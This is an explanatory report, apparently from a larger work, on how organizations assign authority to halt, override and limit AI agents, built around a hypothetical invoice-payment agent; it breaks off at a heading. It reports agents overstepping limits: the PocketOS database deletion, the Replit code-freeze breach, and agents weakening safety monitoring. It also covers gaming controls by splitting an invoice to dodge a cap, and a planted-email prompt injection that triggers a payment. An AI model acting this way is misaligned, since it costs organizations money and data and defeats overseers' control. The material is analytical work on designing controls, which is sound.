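# Who in an organization should hold authority to halt or override an AI agent

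## What halting and overriding an AI agent involve

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and accounts to carry out tasks over several steps, with limited human involvement. For example, an agent can send a refund email, issue the refund and update the customer's record, where a chatbot would only draft the email for someone to send. Organizations now use agents to write and run code, answer customers, change records and, more recently, pay bills. Each organization has to decide who may stop an agent that is going wrong, who may overrule or restart it, and who is accountable for what it did before it was stopped.

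Companies settled the same questions for employees long ago, with signing authority, approval limits and a rule that nobody both makes and approves the same payment. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, argues that companies can extend many of these controls to agents, but that some fail because agents act faster than people can intervene and the threat of dismissal does not deter software.

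*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine in 2025. Anthropic told Claude to choose the stock, set the prices and make a profit. The agent identified demand for specialty drinks and found suppliers, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and ended the month at a loss. A later version, at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. The losses came from a series of small actions, and a manager who corrected one of them would not have stopped the rest.

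### How a model's output becomes an action

A language model on its own produces only output, usually text. Reid and colleagues explain that engineers turn that output into action by adding two pieces of software, a harness and a scaffold. The harness runs a loop in which the model plans a step, the harness carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new input. The scaffold gives the model tools and services, such as a memory or a database connection. A company that wants a person to approve certain steps can put the checkpoint in the harness.

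Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop* that a model given the task of sending an email only produces a request. The email goes out only if a program with access to the email account executes that request, using credentials (the passwords and digital keys that open an account or service). Because that program is conventional software, people can stop it with conventional measures, such as revoking the credentials, closing the account or cutting the connection. The action then fails whatever the model produces.

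Typing "stop" to the agent may not end the task, because the model receives the word as one more piece of input. In a real deployment, several programs share the work, so stopping the agent in one place may leave it running in another.

### What companies let agents do

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports on the consulting firm McKinsey's yearly survey. Among respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 percent said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22 percent. The most common uses were in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. The services firm Genpact used a looser measure in its own survey and found that 79 percent of respondents had agents in production, but only 20 percent said their organizations used them broadly and consistently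 (EconoTimes, *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*, November 2026).

Companies mostly keep agents under tight control. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found two common patterns. Agents used inside the company do work that a person can review or a computer can test, such as research and code. Agents that serve customers do narrow, high-volume jobs, such as pulling data out of submitted documents or answering queries from a handbook.

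Paying suppliers goes further than either, and companies have begun to try it. *AI Agent Completes B2B Supplier Payment in Visa and LianLian Trial* (Grant, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, an agent from the payments company LianLian compared suppliers, placed an order and paid for it within set spending and approval limits. In October, the payment companies BILL, Visa and Billtrust started a live pilot in which agents complete approved invoice payments through suppliers' websites, according to *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026).

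Suppose a mid-sized company has moved past the pilot stage with its AI agent. The agent reads supplier invoices as they arrive by email, matches each one against the purchase order, enters it in the accounting system and instructs the bank to pay. It handles 400 invoices a day, or one every 72 seconds over an eight-hour day. It may make payments of up to $5,000 on its own but needs a person's approval for larger ones.

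To do all this, the agent needs access to email, purchasing records, accounts and the bank. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that a company that grants an agent all of this access can collapse decades of financial controls into a single identity.

### Five powers

In ordinary speech "stopping the agent" can mean any of several things, and a company may want different people to do them.

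| Power | What the person does | With the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Gives or withholds a consent that the agent must obtain before a given action | A manager agrees to a $12,000 payment before the agent sends it |
| Halt | Suspends the agent's activity, in whole or in part, without deciding what should be done instead | A clerk sees duplicate payments and pauses the agent |
| Override | Replaces or reverses a particular decision of the agent with their own | The agent rejects an invoice as a duplicate; a clerk finds that it is genuine and pays it |
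| Revocation | Takes away a permission, account or credential that the agent holds | A security engineer disables the agent's key to the bank |
| Restart | Lets a halted agent resume, with the same or changed permissions | The finance team turns payments back on with a $1,000 limit |

Unlike the rest, approval keeps the agent from acting when people do nothing. If the manager ignores the request for $12,000, the money stays in the bank, whereas the agent keeps paying if the clerk fails to notice the duplicates. Guidance that Singapore issued in January 2026 asks companies to define "significant checkpoints" at which a person must approve the agent's most important actions, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by the digital ministry (MDDI).

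Halting takes less knowledge than overriding. A clerk who sees three payments against one invoice number can halt the agent without knowing which payment, if any, is right, but the clerk has to know that to override it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use "intervention" for correcting an output, halting a process and escalating a decision. The broad term suits their purpose of describing oversight as a whole, but it doesn't distinguish the knowledge each one takes, which matters a good deal when a company decides how many people to trust with each power.

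Halting an agent and revoking its bank credentials are easy to confuse because both can stop payments. A paused agent still has its credentials, so it can pay again as soon as someone lifts the pause. If someone revokes the credentials instead, the agent may keep running, reading invoices and sending payment requests that the bank refuses.

Revocation can also come too late, because someone may withdraw a permission just as the agent is using it. Bucci and Lu describe this race as unavoidable in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for a standards group called the Decentralized Identity Foundation. They want organizations to decide beforehand whether an action already under way may finish, and how to record it. They also warn about systems that check permission only at the start of a session. If the bank connection works that way, the agent may still be making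 payments an hour after an engineer revokes its access.

### Hard cases

Suppose that at three o'clock on a Friday the clerk sees a duplicate payment and halts the agent. About a hundred of the day's invoices are still waiting, and one is due that afternoon. Nobody pays it, and the company owes a late fee. A halt by definition leaves open what should be done instead, but this one determined the outcome for one supplier. It was still a halt because the clerk made no judgment about that invoice and may not have known it existed. If the clerk had looked through the queue, seen the deadline and chosen to let it pass, the pause would have been an override of the agent's decision to pay. The supplier can't tell the two apart, but they require different knowledge and probably different people within the company.

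Perez shows that engineers faced the problem of stopping systems safely long before AI. Anyone may press the red button on an escalator because stopping it is generally safe, although a sudden stop can throw riders off their feet. Abruptly halting a chemical plant can release heat and pressure that the running process keeps under control, so trained operators shut it down in a set order. On a railway, stopping one train affects every train behind it. Machinery standards therefore distinguish between a stop that cuts the power immediately and a controlled stop that cuts it only after the machine has stopped.

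Halting the invoice agent is somewhat like shutting down the plant. Perez notes that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and somebody has to close each one. Safety engineers use the term "safe state" for a condition in which a halted system does no further harm and leaves no dangerous half-finished work. For the invoice agent, this means that the company's books match the bank's. If the bank has paid an invoice that the accounts still show as open, the agent may pay it again when it restarts.

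An agent's action can also be stopped without anyone halting or overriding the agent. At two in the morning the agent tries to pay $7,000, and the harness blocks the payment because nobody has approved it. Nobody has halted the agent, which goes on to the next invoice, and nobody has overridden it, since no one has looked at the payment. The block is a limit on what the agent may do, and the person exercising authority is whoever set that limit, perhaps months before. Bucci and Lu want such rules to deny by default, so that an action does not go ahead if the software cannot confirm that it is authorized, for instance because the network is down. They also distinguish escalation, in which the system suspends an action and refers it to a person, from interruption, in which a person with the authority to do so steps in.

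A rule can also halt the agent entirely by pausing it, say after 50 payments in ten minutes. The halt again traces back to the person who chose that limit. A company that relies on standing rules still has to decide who may write them and who may loosen them.

An override cannot always undo the effects of an agent's action. The clerk can reverse an entry in the accounts at any time, but once the money has reached the supplier's bank, reversing the entry corrects only the record, and the clerk has to ask the supplier to return the money.

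### The people involved

Reid and colleagues hold that for every agent there should be an identifiable party who answers for its actions, for the business process it carries out and for the guardrails around it. Several other people have a hand in the matter too. In the invoice company they are:

- The user, who gives the agent work or relies on what it does. Here that is anyone in purchasing who forwards an invoice to it.
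- The owner, the named manager answerable inside the organization for the agent and its results. Here that is the accounts payable manager.
- The overseer, whose assigned job is to watch the agent at work and to intervene. Here that is a clerk on the accounts payable team.
- The control function, meaning the risk, compliance, security and audit staff who do not report to the business unit that uses the agent.
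- The executives and the board, who pass power down to everyone above. The chief financial officer is the executive closest to the agent.
- The provider, the outside company that supplies the model or the agent product. The invoice company itself is the deployer, the organization that puts the agent to use.

In a smaller firm, one person may fill two or three of these roles. According to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, the Singapore guidance advises companies to explicitly divide responsibilities among decision makers, product teams and cybersecurity teams, and to define outside suppliers' responsibilities by contract. Gaube and colleagues likewise argue that an organization has to name and train its overseers, because oversight does not happen by accident.

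### Authority, capacity, responsibility and liability

Being "in charge of" an agent can mean four different things. Authority is the organization's permission to stop the agent. Capacity is the practical ability to stop it, which takes access, knowledge and enough time. Responsibility is the duty to stop it when necessary. Liability is having to pay if things go wrong.

At the invoice company, authority, ability, duty and liability can easily end up with different people. The chief financial officer has the authority to halt the agent but has never logged in to the system that runs it. An IT administrator could disable the agent's bank key in a minute, but no policy allows it. The clerk has a duty to catch bad payments and has 72 seconds to check each payment. If a payment goes astray, the company bears the loss first, regardless of what any of them did.

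Bucci and Lu similarly distinguish what an agent is able to do from what it has a right to do. They observe that norms and personal accountability keep the two separate among people, but that in software, being able to act amounts to having permission unless someone builds in a check. The same problem arises with stop commands, since a person may be able to stop an agent without having the authority to do so. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges when a stranger told it to. The stranger had no authority over the agent but had changed his display name to match the owner's.

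The power to switch an agent off is also not enough to give someone authority over what it does. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) makes this point about ownership and legal answerability too. The owner of a self-driving car does have that authority, because the owner sets the destination and can override the trip. A security engineer who can cut off the invoice agent has no say in which suppliers it pays.

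Some evidence indicates whether the technical means to stop a system or the authority to use them tends to be missing. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm from a public database. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 that he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the gap for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional, meaning that someone had a practical means to intervene but no one had clear authority to use it. For physical harms and for agentic systems, the gap was mostly technical. The incidents range from deepfakes to robots, so they are a rough guide to any one company. An invoice agent belongs in both groups because it is an agentic system whose errors cost money, so its deployer has reason to check for both gaps.

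A rule of thumb from research on human-machine systems ties three of the four together. As *Meaningful human control* (2021) reports it, a person's ability to control a system should not be smaller than their authority over it, and their authority should not be smaller than their responsibility:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

The clerk who has to catch duplicate payments therefore needs permission to halt the agent without asking first, and a control that works before the next payment leaves. Gaube and colleagues describe the alternative as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for harm they have no means to prevent. An IT administrator who can do more than policy allows doesn't break the rule, though a security team might object. The rule also doesn't cover liability, which depends on law and contract, and the company may have to pay for an error that none of its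 employees could have stopped.

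## Signing authority and approval limits applied to agents

The invoice agent's $5,000 limit is modeled on the approval limits that companies set for their staff. A clerk can commit the company to a small sum, a manager to a larger one, and only the board to the largest, so the obvious way to limit an agent is to add it to the same scheme as a junior employee. Much of the scheme also works for agents, but it works for employees partly because of things that companies never wrote down.

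### How companies delegate authority to people

A company's power to spend money and sign contracts starts with its board of directors. By resolution, the board lets the chief executive or the chief financial officer commit the company up to some amount, and it keeps certain decisions, such as borrowing, for itself. A written delegation-of-authority policy then hands smaller portions to the roles below. The policy often includes a matrix that sets kinds of commitment against roles. At the invoice company it might look like this:

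| Commitment | Clerk | Accounts payable manager | Chief financial officer | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an invoice that matches a purchase order | Up to $5,000 | Up to $25,000 | Up to $500,000 | Any amount |
| Add a supplier or change its bank details | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sign a supply contract | No | No | Up to $500,000 | Any amount |
| Borrow money | No | No | No | Any amount |

Under this matrix, a $24,000 invoice needs the accounts payable manager's approval. Authority attaches to the role, so a clerk who moves to the marketing department loses it. A manager on holiday may sub-delegate to a deputy, up to the manager's own $25,000 limit, until the manager returns. These rules are internal, and whether they bind a supplier who never saw the policy is a separate legal question.

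Nearly 90 percent of the companies in a 2025 survey had such a policy, according to EY's *Ernst & Young LLP and the Society for Corporate Governance release* (2025). The accounting firm surveyed more than 200 members of the society, an association of corporate secretaries and company lawyers. Companies that employ them probably have more formal governance than most, so the share among all companies is likely lower.

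Delegation of authority policies are common, but companies don't always maintain them. In EY's *How delegation of authority (DOA) can enhance operational efficiency*, 73 percent of respondents said their companies manage the policy centrally, and 54 percent preferred to combine a memo with a matrix. But only 40 percent reported regular training on updates, and 49 percent had no formal policy on materiality, the size at which a commitment counts as significant. Respondents also had trouble tracking and enforcing the limits. A policy can still work tolerably well when employees only partly know it, because those who are unsure can ask.

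### From the matrix to an agent's permissions

For an agent, someone has to turn each line of the matrix into a setting that software enforces. The elements match up fairly well:

| In the policy for people | In an agent's permissions | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the amount | Spending cap | $5,000 per payment |
| Kind of commitment | Access to particular tools | Can pay suppliers already on file but cannot add one |
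| Expiry | Short-lived credentials | A bank key that lapses after each payment run |
| Sub-delegation | Permissions for any agent that it starts | A helper that reads invoices gets no bank key |

The spending cap is the simplest limit to set. In the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for companies produced with the consulting firm Capgemini, caps also cover what the agent costs to run. An agent that calls a model in a loop can run up a large bill without paying any supplier.

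Limiting the kinds of commitment an agent can make takes more care, because access to a tool permits everything the tool can do. An agent with unrestricted access to the bank's payment tool, for example, can pay any account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, proposes limits at several levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, what the agent may put into the request, how much data comes back, and what it may pass on to other agents. The rule that the invoice agent pays only suppliers on file is a limit on the contents of the request. The review also warns that an agent's powers can grow without any change of policy. If the company approves an agent that reads invoices and an engineer later connects it to the bank, the agent can then make payments, and the review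 recommends a fresh approval at that point.

A deputy's authority ends on a set date, but an agent may finish its task long before its credential expires. If the morning's payment run ends at ten and the bank key lasts until midnight, the agent has fourteen hours of access that nobody intended. Surapani and colleagues favor issuing authority only when a particular action needs it. They add that a call that was proper as the first step of a task may be improper as the fiftieth if the user has changed the instructions in between.

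Sub-delegation arises when one agent starts another. The World Economic Forum's rule is that the second agent may do only what both agents have permission to do:

authority of the second agent in this task = its own permissions ∩ those of the agent that started it

Suppose the invoice agent, which can pay up to $5,000 to suppliers on file, calls on a currency agent that can pay up to $20,000 to foreign suppliers. Any payment they make together must fall within both agents' limits, so they can pay up to $5,000 to foreign suppliers on file. Without this rule, the invoice agent could get around its own limit by routing larger payments through the currency agent.

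Surapani and colleagues describe how this can go wrong. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One email contains a payment request planted by an outsider. The agent forwards the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only. The finance agent holds a valid credential, so the bank pays. The Forum's rule would block the payment because the first agent had no authority to pay anyone.

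Bucci and Lu call the narrowing of authority at each handover "attenuation" and note that some systems cannot issue a permission narrower than the one the issuer holds. People then share credentials to get the work done, and afterward nobody can tell from the records who did what.

### Where the comparison with employees fails

The World Economic Forum compares setting up an agent to taking on a new employee, but says the similarity is only structural, because agents lack clear legal status, moral responsibility and any reputation to protect. A clerk with a $5,000 limit knows that paying $8,000 could mean losing the job. Companies rely on this deterrent so heavily that their payment systems may not enforce the limit. The clerk's bank login might allow payments of up to $50,000. If the company gives an agent the same login, the agent can also pay up to $50,000.

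Employees also fill gaps in the rules. Bucci and Lu write that a human delegate who reaches an unclear limit can interpret it, ask about it or decline to act, whereas an automated system acts as far as its rules permit. Some current agents do stop and ask, so this contrast is slightly too strong. The Stack quotes a spokesperson for Amazon's cloud business, AWS, who said that its coding tool Kiro requests authorization by default before it acts. But a company cannot count on an agent always asking. Surapani and colleagues credit training with reducing how often models propose unauthorized actions, but they still want a separate program to make the final check because training does not guarantee compliance.

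A limit on each payment doesn't cap the total an agent can lose. A clerk who checks 40 invoices a day with a $5,000 limit can lose at most $200,000 in a day. An agent that checks 400 a day under the same limit could lose $2 million. If a fault made it pay once a second, it could send out $18 million in an hour, provided the account held that much. The clerk's working pace kept the daily total down, but the policy didn't include a limit on pace.

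Copying agents causes a similar problem. An engineer can start ten copies of an agent in minutes, each with its own $5,000 limit and the same faults. Ten clerks would take months to hire and would rarely all make the same mistake at once. The World Economic Forum notes that a single weakness in a model can spread through every agent a company has built on it.

### Splitting an invoice

Suppose a supplier sends an invoice for $24,000. The agent tries to pay it, and the harness blocks the payment because it exceeds the $5,000 limit. The agent's instructions are to pay invoices on time, so it sends five payments of $4,800 instead. An employee would recognize this as a way to evade the limit, and auditors look for it, but the harness allows all five payments because it checks each one separately.

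A second limit, of $10,000 per supplier per day, catches it:

| Payment | Amount | Total to the supplier that day | Under the daily cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4,800 | $4,800 | Yes |
| Second | $4,800 | $9,600 | Yes |
| Third | $4,800 | $14,400 | No |

The cap stops the third payment, after the agent has already paid $9,600. But the cap resets at midnight, so if the agent tries again, it can send two more payments on the second day and the last on the third. The supplier then has all $24,000 without a manager seeing the invoice. A better limit applies to the total paid against the same invoice or purchase order, however long the payments take. With a threshold of $5,000 per purchase order, the second payment would need the manager's approval.

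The payment system should keep the running total of payments, because every copy of the agent has to use it. If each copy kept its own total, three copies could pay the whole invoice in a day, with two sending two payments each and the third sending one.

Caps also block legitimate payments. If a supplier sent three genuine invoices for $4,000 each on one day, the third would exceed the daily cap. It makes sense for the software to send the blocked payment to a person, who can quickly see that it is legitimate.

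Limits on combined actions are easy to set for payments, because the amounts can be added up. In general, though, Surapani and colleagues name such limits as one of the main unsolved problems in controlling agents. For example, an agent may have permission to read a sensitive file and permission to send email, where harm comes only from doing one after the other. They find proposals for tracking where information came from and where it may go, but no settled method.

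### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to run their reservations and payments. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent doing routine work for the company hit a problem with a credential. According to The Daily WTF, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the live database. It searched through files, found a key to the company's account at its hosting provider, Railway, and sent the command. The founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups stored with the data.

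Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. PocketOS had created the key only to add and remove web domains, and the key was stored in a file unrelated to the agent's task. The agent also had safety rules, and when someone asked it to explain, it listed the ones it had broken. The list is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can generate a plausible explanation after the fact. It does suggest that the rules were available to the agent and did not stop it.

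The key could do far more than PocketOS intended. Giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that Railway offered keys restricted to a single project but this one had the widest access available, and concedes that the process for creating keys did not make the choice obvious. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted the volume immediately. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane put more weight on these surrounding systems than on the model's behavior.

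The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Railway later recovered the data. It extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface, added a delay before backups are deleted, and promised to review how customers choose a key's access.

An overseer's ability should be at least as great as their authority, but for the agent itself the company should want the reverse:

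ability ≤ authority

An agent should be able to do only what it has permission to do. At PocketOS, the agent had permission to work on web domains but could act on the entire account.

Written instructions are a poor substitute for technical limits on an agent. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted production data belonging to a customer, SaaStr. SaaStr had ordered a freeze on code changes and repeated the order in eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent kept changing code. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit then began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its recovery tools and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. Unlike the warnings, the separation doesn't depend on the agent's compliance.

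In December 2025, AWS had a brief interruption to a service that shows customers their costs. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role rather than AI, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. According to The Decoder, the *Financial Times* reported that AWS had given its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, without requiring a second person's approval. Access was too broad in both accounts, so the dispute over AI's role matters less for setting limits. Amazon has since required peer review for production access, a form of the two-person rule.

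### Proposals for setting an agent's authority

The World Economic Forum proposes a written authorization for each use of an agent, called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. A company that uses the same agent to pay suppliers and to chase unpaid bills would write two. The first two of the profile's seven sections record what the agent is for, who owns it, which systems and data it uses, and which countries it works in. The third sorts the agent's actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. For the agent paying suppliers, paying a matched invoice of up to $5,000 is permitted, paying a larger one is conditional on a manager's approval, and changing a supplier's bank details is prohibited. A register lists each action with serious consequences, why it is serious, whether anyone can reverse it, who approves it and where a disputed case goes.

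The fourth section requires the company to name the technical control that enforces each boundary in the third, so that the limits don't exist only on paper. The company may not rely solely on another AI to guard a critical boundary. The remaining sections cover the evidence needed before the agent may start or gain more power, the record of incidents and changes, and the required signatures of both the owner and a separate person who accepts the risk. The Forum developed the profile through working groups, workshops and interviews, and expects to revise it as the technology matures, so companies should treat it as a well-organized checklist with no track record yet.

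MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, from a research center at the MIT Sloan School of Management, starts from the decision instead of the agent. Its matrix asks how clearly the data settle the answer (ambiguity) and how much a wrong answer would cost (risk). That gives four types of decision:

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity | Routine: automate, with a person watching for patterns | Consequential: automate within guardrails, with a person handling exceptions |
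| High ambiguity | Exploratory: people and AI work it out together | Strategic: people lead, AI gathers and analyzes |

A delegation matrix for employees sorts decisions by amount, so it mostly captures risk. For agents, it is useful to sort by ambiguity as well. A $900 invoice for "consulting" with no purchase order is well under the agent's limit, but the records don't establish whether the company owes it. A $4,000 invoice that matches its purchase order to the cent is safer to leave to the agent.

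The center's main example is One New Zealand, a telecommunications company with more than fifty agents in early 2026. Some of them upgrade customers' plans and open support tickets. The company's leaders decided that it must never get a customer's price wrong, and they used that rule to determine which customer interactions needed a person. A limit on dollar amounts could not express the rule, because an error of any size breaks it. Every agent also has a named business owner. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles accounts, and a finance leader who worked with the AI team ran it day to day.

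The research draws on interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, and One New Zealand approved the material about itself. It is good evidence of how such companies divide up decisions, but only weak evidence that this prevents errors. The two proposals would treat the invoice agent similarly. The Forum wants a checkpoint for every consequential action, but it allows the checkpoint to be a software rule when the volume is too high for people, which is close to automating within guardrails.

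Bucci and Lu address a gap between written policy and payment. A credential that permits payments usually carries none of the policy's conditions, such as paying only for goods that arrived undamaged. They want software to check each action against the conditions that hold at that moment, and to record the action together with the authority for it. If the company pays a disputed invoice, an auditor could then see which rule allowed the payment and who wrote that rule. They would also treat loosening these checks, for example to make the system faster, as a risk decision that somebody has to authorize. Their draft specifies requirements but does not include a working system, and the hardest requirement is turning a policy in ordinary language into rules a computer can apply.

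### Whether limits defeat the purpose

A serious objection to these limits is that a company listing every permitted action seems to be paying for an agent and turning it back into a script. By the World Economic Forum's own test, a job suits an agent if the company can describe the goal but not every step. If it can script the steps in advance, ordinary automation will do. Surapani and colleagues also argue that agents are valuable because they are flexible. Tight limits also send more requests to managers, who may start approving them without looking.

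The objection is much weaker against limits on the consequences of an agent's actions than against limits on the steps it takes. A cap on payments, for example, doesn't restrict how the invoice agent searches for a missing purchase order. The organization can also change the limits over time.

One reason to widen an agent's limits is that an action has become reversible. With Railway's 48-hour delay, an agent can now delete a volume by mistake without destroying a business, so a customer can reasonably let it manage volumes. The invoice company could similarly schedule payments for the next day, which would leave time to cancel a wrong one. It could then raise the agent's limit for invoices that can wait a day.

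The other reason is track record. One New Zealand starts new agents on small groups of customers and checks the results before expanding. The Forum's "promotion gates" set out in advance the evidence an agent needs before it gets more authority. The invoice agent builds a record much faster than a clerk could, but even thousands of correct payments can't rule out occasional errors. If a process has run *n* times without an error, its error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. After ten working days and 4,000 correct payments, that upper bound is 3/4,000, or 0.075 percent. At 400 payments a day, an error rate that high would mean a wrong payment every three or four days. Lowering the upper bound to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 correct payments, or 75 working days.

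The calculation also assumes that future payments will resemble past ones. Thousands of correct payments under $5,000 are weak evidence that the agent can handle a $24,000 invoice, which may involve a contract, staged deliveries and a more motivated fraudster. A better test is to have the agent prepare the large payments while the manager still approves them, and to count how often the manager has to correct one. This count will miss any errors the manager overlooks.

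A change of model also weakens the agent's record as evidence. The Forum wants companies to assess such changes against the existing authorization and to gather new evidence where they affect what the agent may do. Suppose the invoice company raises the limit to $25,000 because of 75 good days, and the provider then replaces the model. The company earned that record with a system it no longer runs, so it should return the limit to $5,000 until the new model has its own record.

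## Separation of duties when agents do the work

Approval limits cap the amount that one person or agent can commit the company to. Separation of duties applies whatever the amount, and bars any one person or system from both carrying out and approving the same transaction. In the simplest case, one clerk enters an invoice and another checks it before the company pays it.

The economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen explained why organizations separate duties in *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983). They divided a decision into four steps: initiation (proposing what to do), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation (carrying them out) and monitoring (measuring the results and rewarding people accordingly). People who propose and carry out decisions but bear little of the cost have reason to favor themselves, so Fama and Jensen expected organizations that rely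 on such people to give ratification and monitoring to somebody else.

| Step | Before the agent | With the agent, up to $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | A clerk enters the invoice | The agent |
| Ratification | A second clerk approves it | Nobody, beyond the standing limit |
| Implementation | The treasury team sends the payment | The agent |
| Monitoring | An accountant compares the books with the bank statement | The accountant, unless the agent does this too |

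According to BDO's *Modernizing Segregation of Duties*, separation of duties aims to ensure that no individual can initiate, approve, carry out and conceal a transaction without detection. A clerk who can both add suppliers and pay them can invent a supplier and collect the money. A clerk who both sends payments and reconciles the bank statement can hide a theft. Separating duties also catches honest mistakes, such as typing $42,000 instead of $4,200.

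Two employees can still defeat the rule by colluding, but a thief has to find a willing partner and risks being reported. Agents offer less of this protection. If an instruction that an outsider hid in an invoice misleads the agent that pays, it may also mislead a second agent that reads the same invoice.

### What US law requires of listed companies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each quarterly and annual report, and to certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them. Section 404 requires management to report each year on whether the controls over financial reporting work. At larger listed companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

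Neither section lists the duties a company has to separate. That detail comes from the framework management uses to test its controls. The most common one, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, is the 2013 framework from COSO, a body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations. Under it, companies should separate incompatible duties or use another control where they can't. If one employee can both create a supplier and pay it, an auditor may report a weakness, and if the weakness is serious enough, management cannot call its controls effective.

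The law assumes that people design, run and monitor the controls, that a company can identify who ran each one, and that an auditor can reconstruct the evidence. Li identifies six gaps between these assumptions and how agents work. The central one is that a chief executive may certify accounts that depend on reasoning nobody can reconstruct. Li's examples of the resulting weaknesses are hypothetical, and the problem is milder for some tasks. An auditor can repeat the match from the documents when the invoice agent pays a matched invoice, but will find it harder to establish why the agent accepted one that did not quite match.

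COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (February 2026) applies COSO's framework to generative AI and tells companies to treat an AI system's output as a claim that needs evidence. It also distinguishes approving an output from checking it. If AI matches accounting entries to documents, the company is relying on the AI when a manager approves them using only the AI's output, but not when the manager redoes the matching for all items or a sample. A company that relies on the AI should keep a record of the prompt, the settings, the model version and how it chose its samples.

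If the manager who must approve the $12,000 invoice reads only the agent's summary before clicking "approve", two names appear in the record but only the agent has examined the invoice. Deloitte advises companies to use COSO's guidance, which is not law, as an extension of the 2013 framework rather than as a rulebook.

### How agents defeat the separation

A company loses the separation most easily by giving one agent the access of several employees. The invoice agent already enters invoices and instructs the bank. If it also reconciles the bank statement, it performs the check that should find its own wrong payments. Software that searches for employees with conflicting access may miss this. *Control 2.8*, part of a guide to governing agents in financial firms, warns that automated accounts log in with an application's credentials and belong to no user group, so checks based on user groups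 miss them. It recommends reviewing their permissions separately every quarter.

Dividing the work among several agents helps only if the company also reviews what they do together. Acciarri and Sullivan (2026), in *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, describe a technology company with separate agents for sales, recording revenue, buying outside services and pay. No agent had conflicting access, and the agents passed every access review. But a closed sale triggered all four, and nobody reviewed the economics of the whole deal. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 cases in which the company had paid more in commission than it earned on the sale. The example illustrates how the failure happens but doesn't establish how common it is. Acciarri and Sullivan, who work at the accounting firm PwC, do not name the company, and the case may be a composite.

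The invoice company could make the same mistake. Suppose one agent registers suppliers from an online form, another raises purchase orders when a department emails a request, and the invoice agent pays the invoices. A fraudster who fills in the form, fakes the email and sends a $4,900 invoice gets paid, even though no agent could perform more than one step.

Checking permissions again at every handoff, as *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes, would not catch this fraud, because each agent has permission for its own step. The company needs a rule about the whole transaction, for example that no agent may pay a supplier that another agent registered until a person has confirmed the supplier by phone. To apply such a rule, the systems must share a transaction identifier, which Acciarri and Sullivan also recommend. COSO adds that software routing work between agents and people can itself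 create forbidden combinations of duties, and recommends that companies simulate routing changes before they go live.

A person can also hold conflicting powers through an agent. An engineer who can raise the invoice agent's matching tolerance from 1 percent to 10 percent, and who also clears the invoices it flags, can let a friend's inflated bills through without handling any payments. BDO treats the power to change approval paths or tolerances, or to build bots, as equivalent to a traditional access conflict. COSO wants companies to have different people configure an AI system and approve its output. In its example, an agent posts accounting entries automatically only when its confidence is above a tested threshold. Several people must approve any change to that threshold, and the company logs the change and checks a sample of the results afterward.

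Software can enforce this separation. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a system for managing the documents that agents rely on, in which nobody may approve a version they wrote. The system enforces the rule when a document's status changes, not in the user interface, so a user cannot evade it with a different program. *L3M* (2026) ties each approval to the exact contents of the program approved, which prevents someone from changing the program after sign-off. A payment approval could similarly name the invoice number, amount and bank account, and lapse if any of them changed.

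An agent that can change its own limits or monitoring can bypass all of these controls. A company may grant that power by accident, for example by storing the limits in a code repository that a coding agent can edit. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. In L3M, an agent can grant permissions to agents it starts but never to itself. COSO asks for two people to control any change to anomaly-detection rules. The invoice company can get most of this protection by keeping the limits and logs in systems that the agent has no permission to alter.

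### Whether one agent can check another

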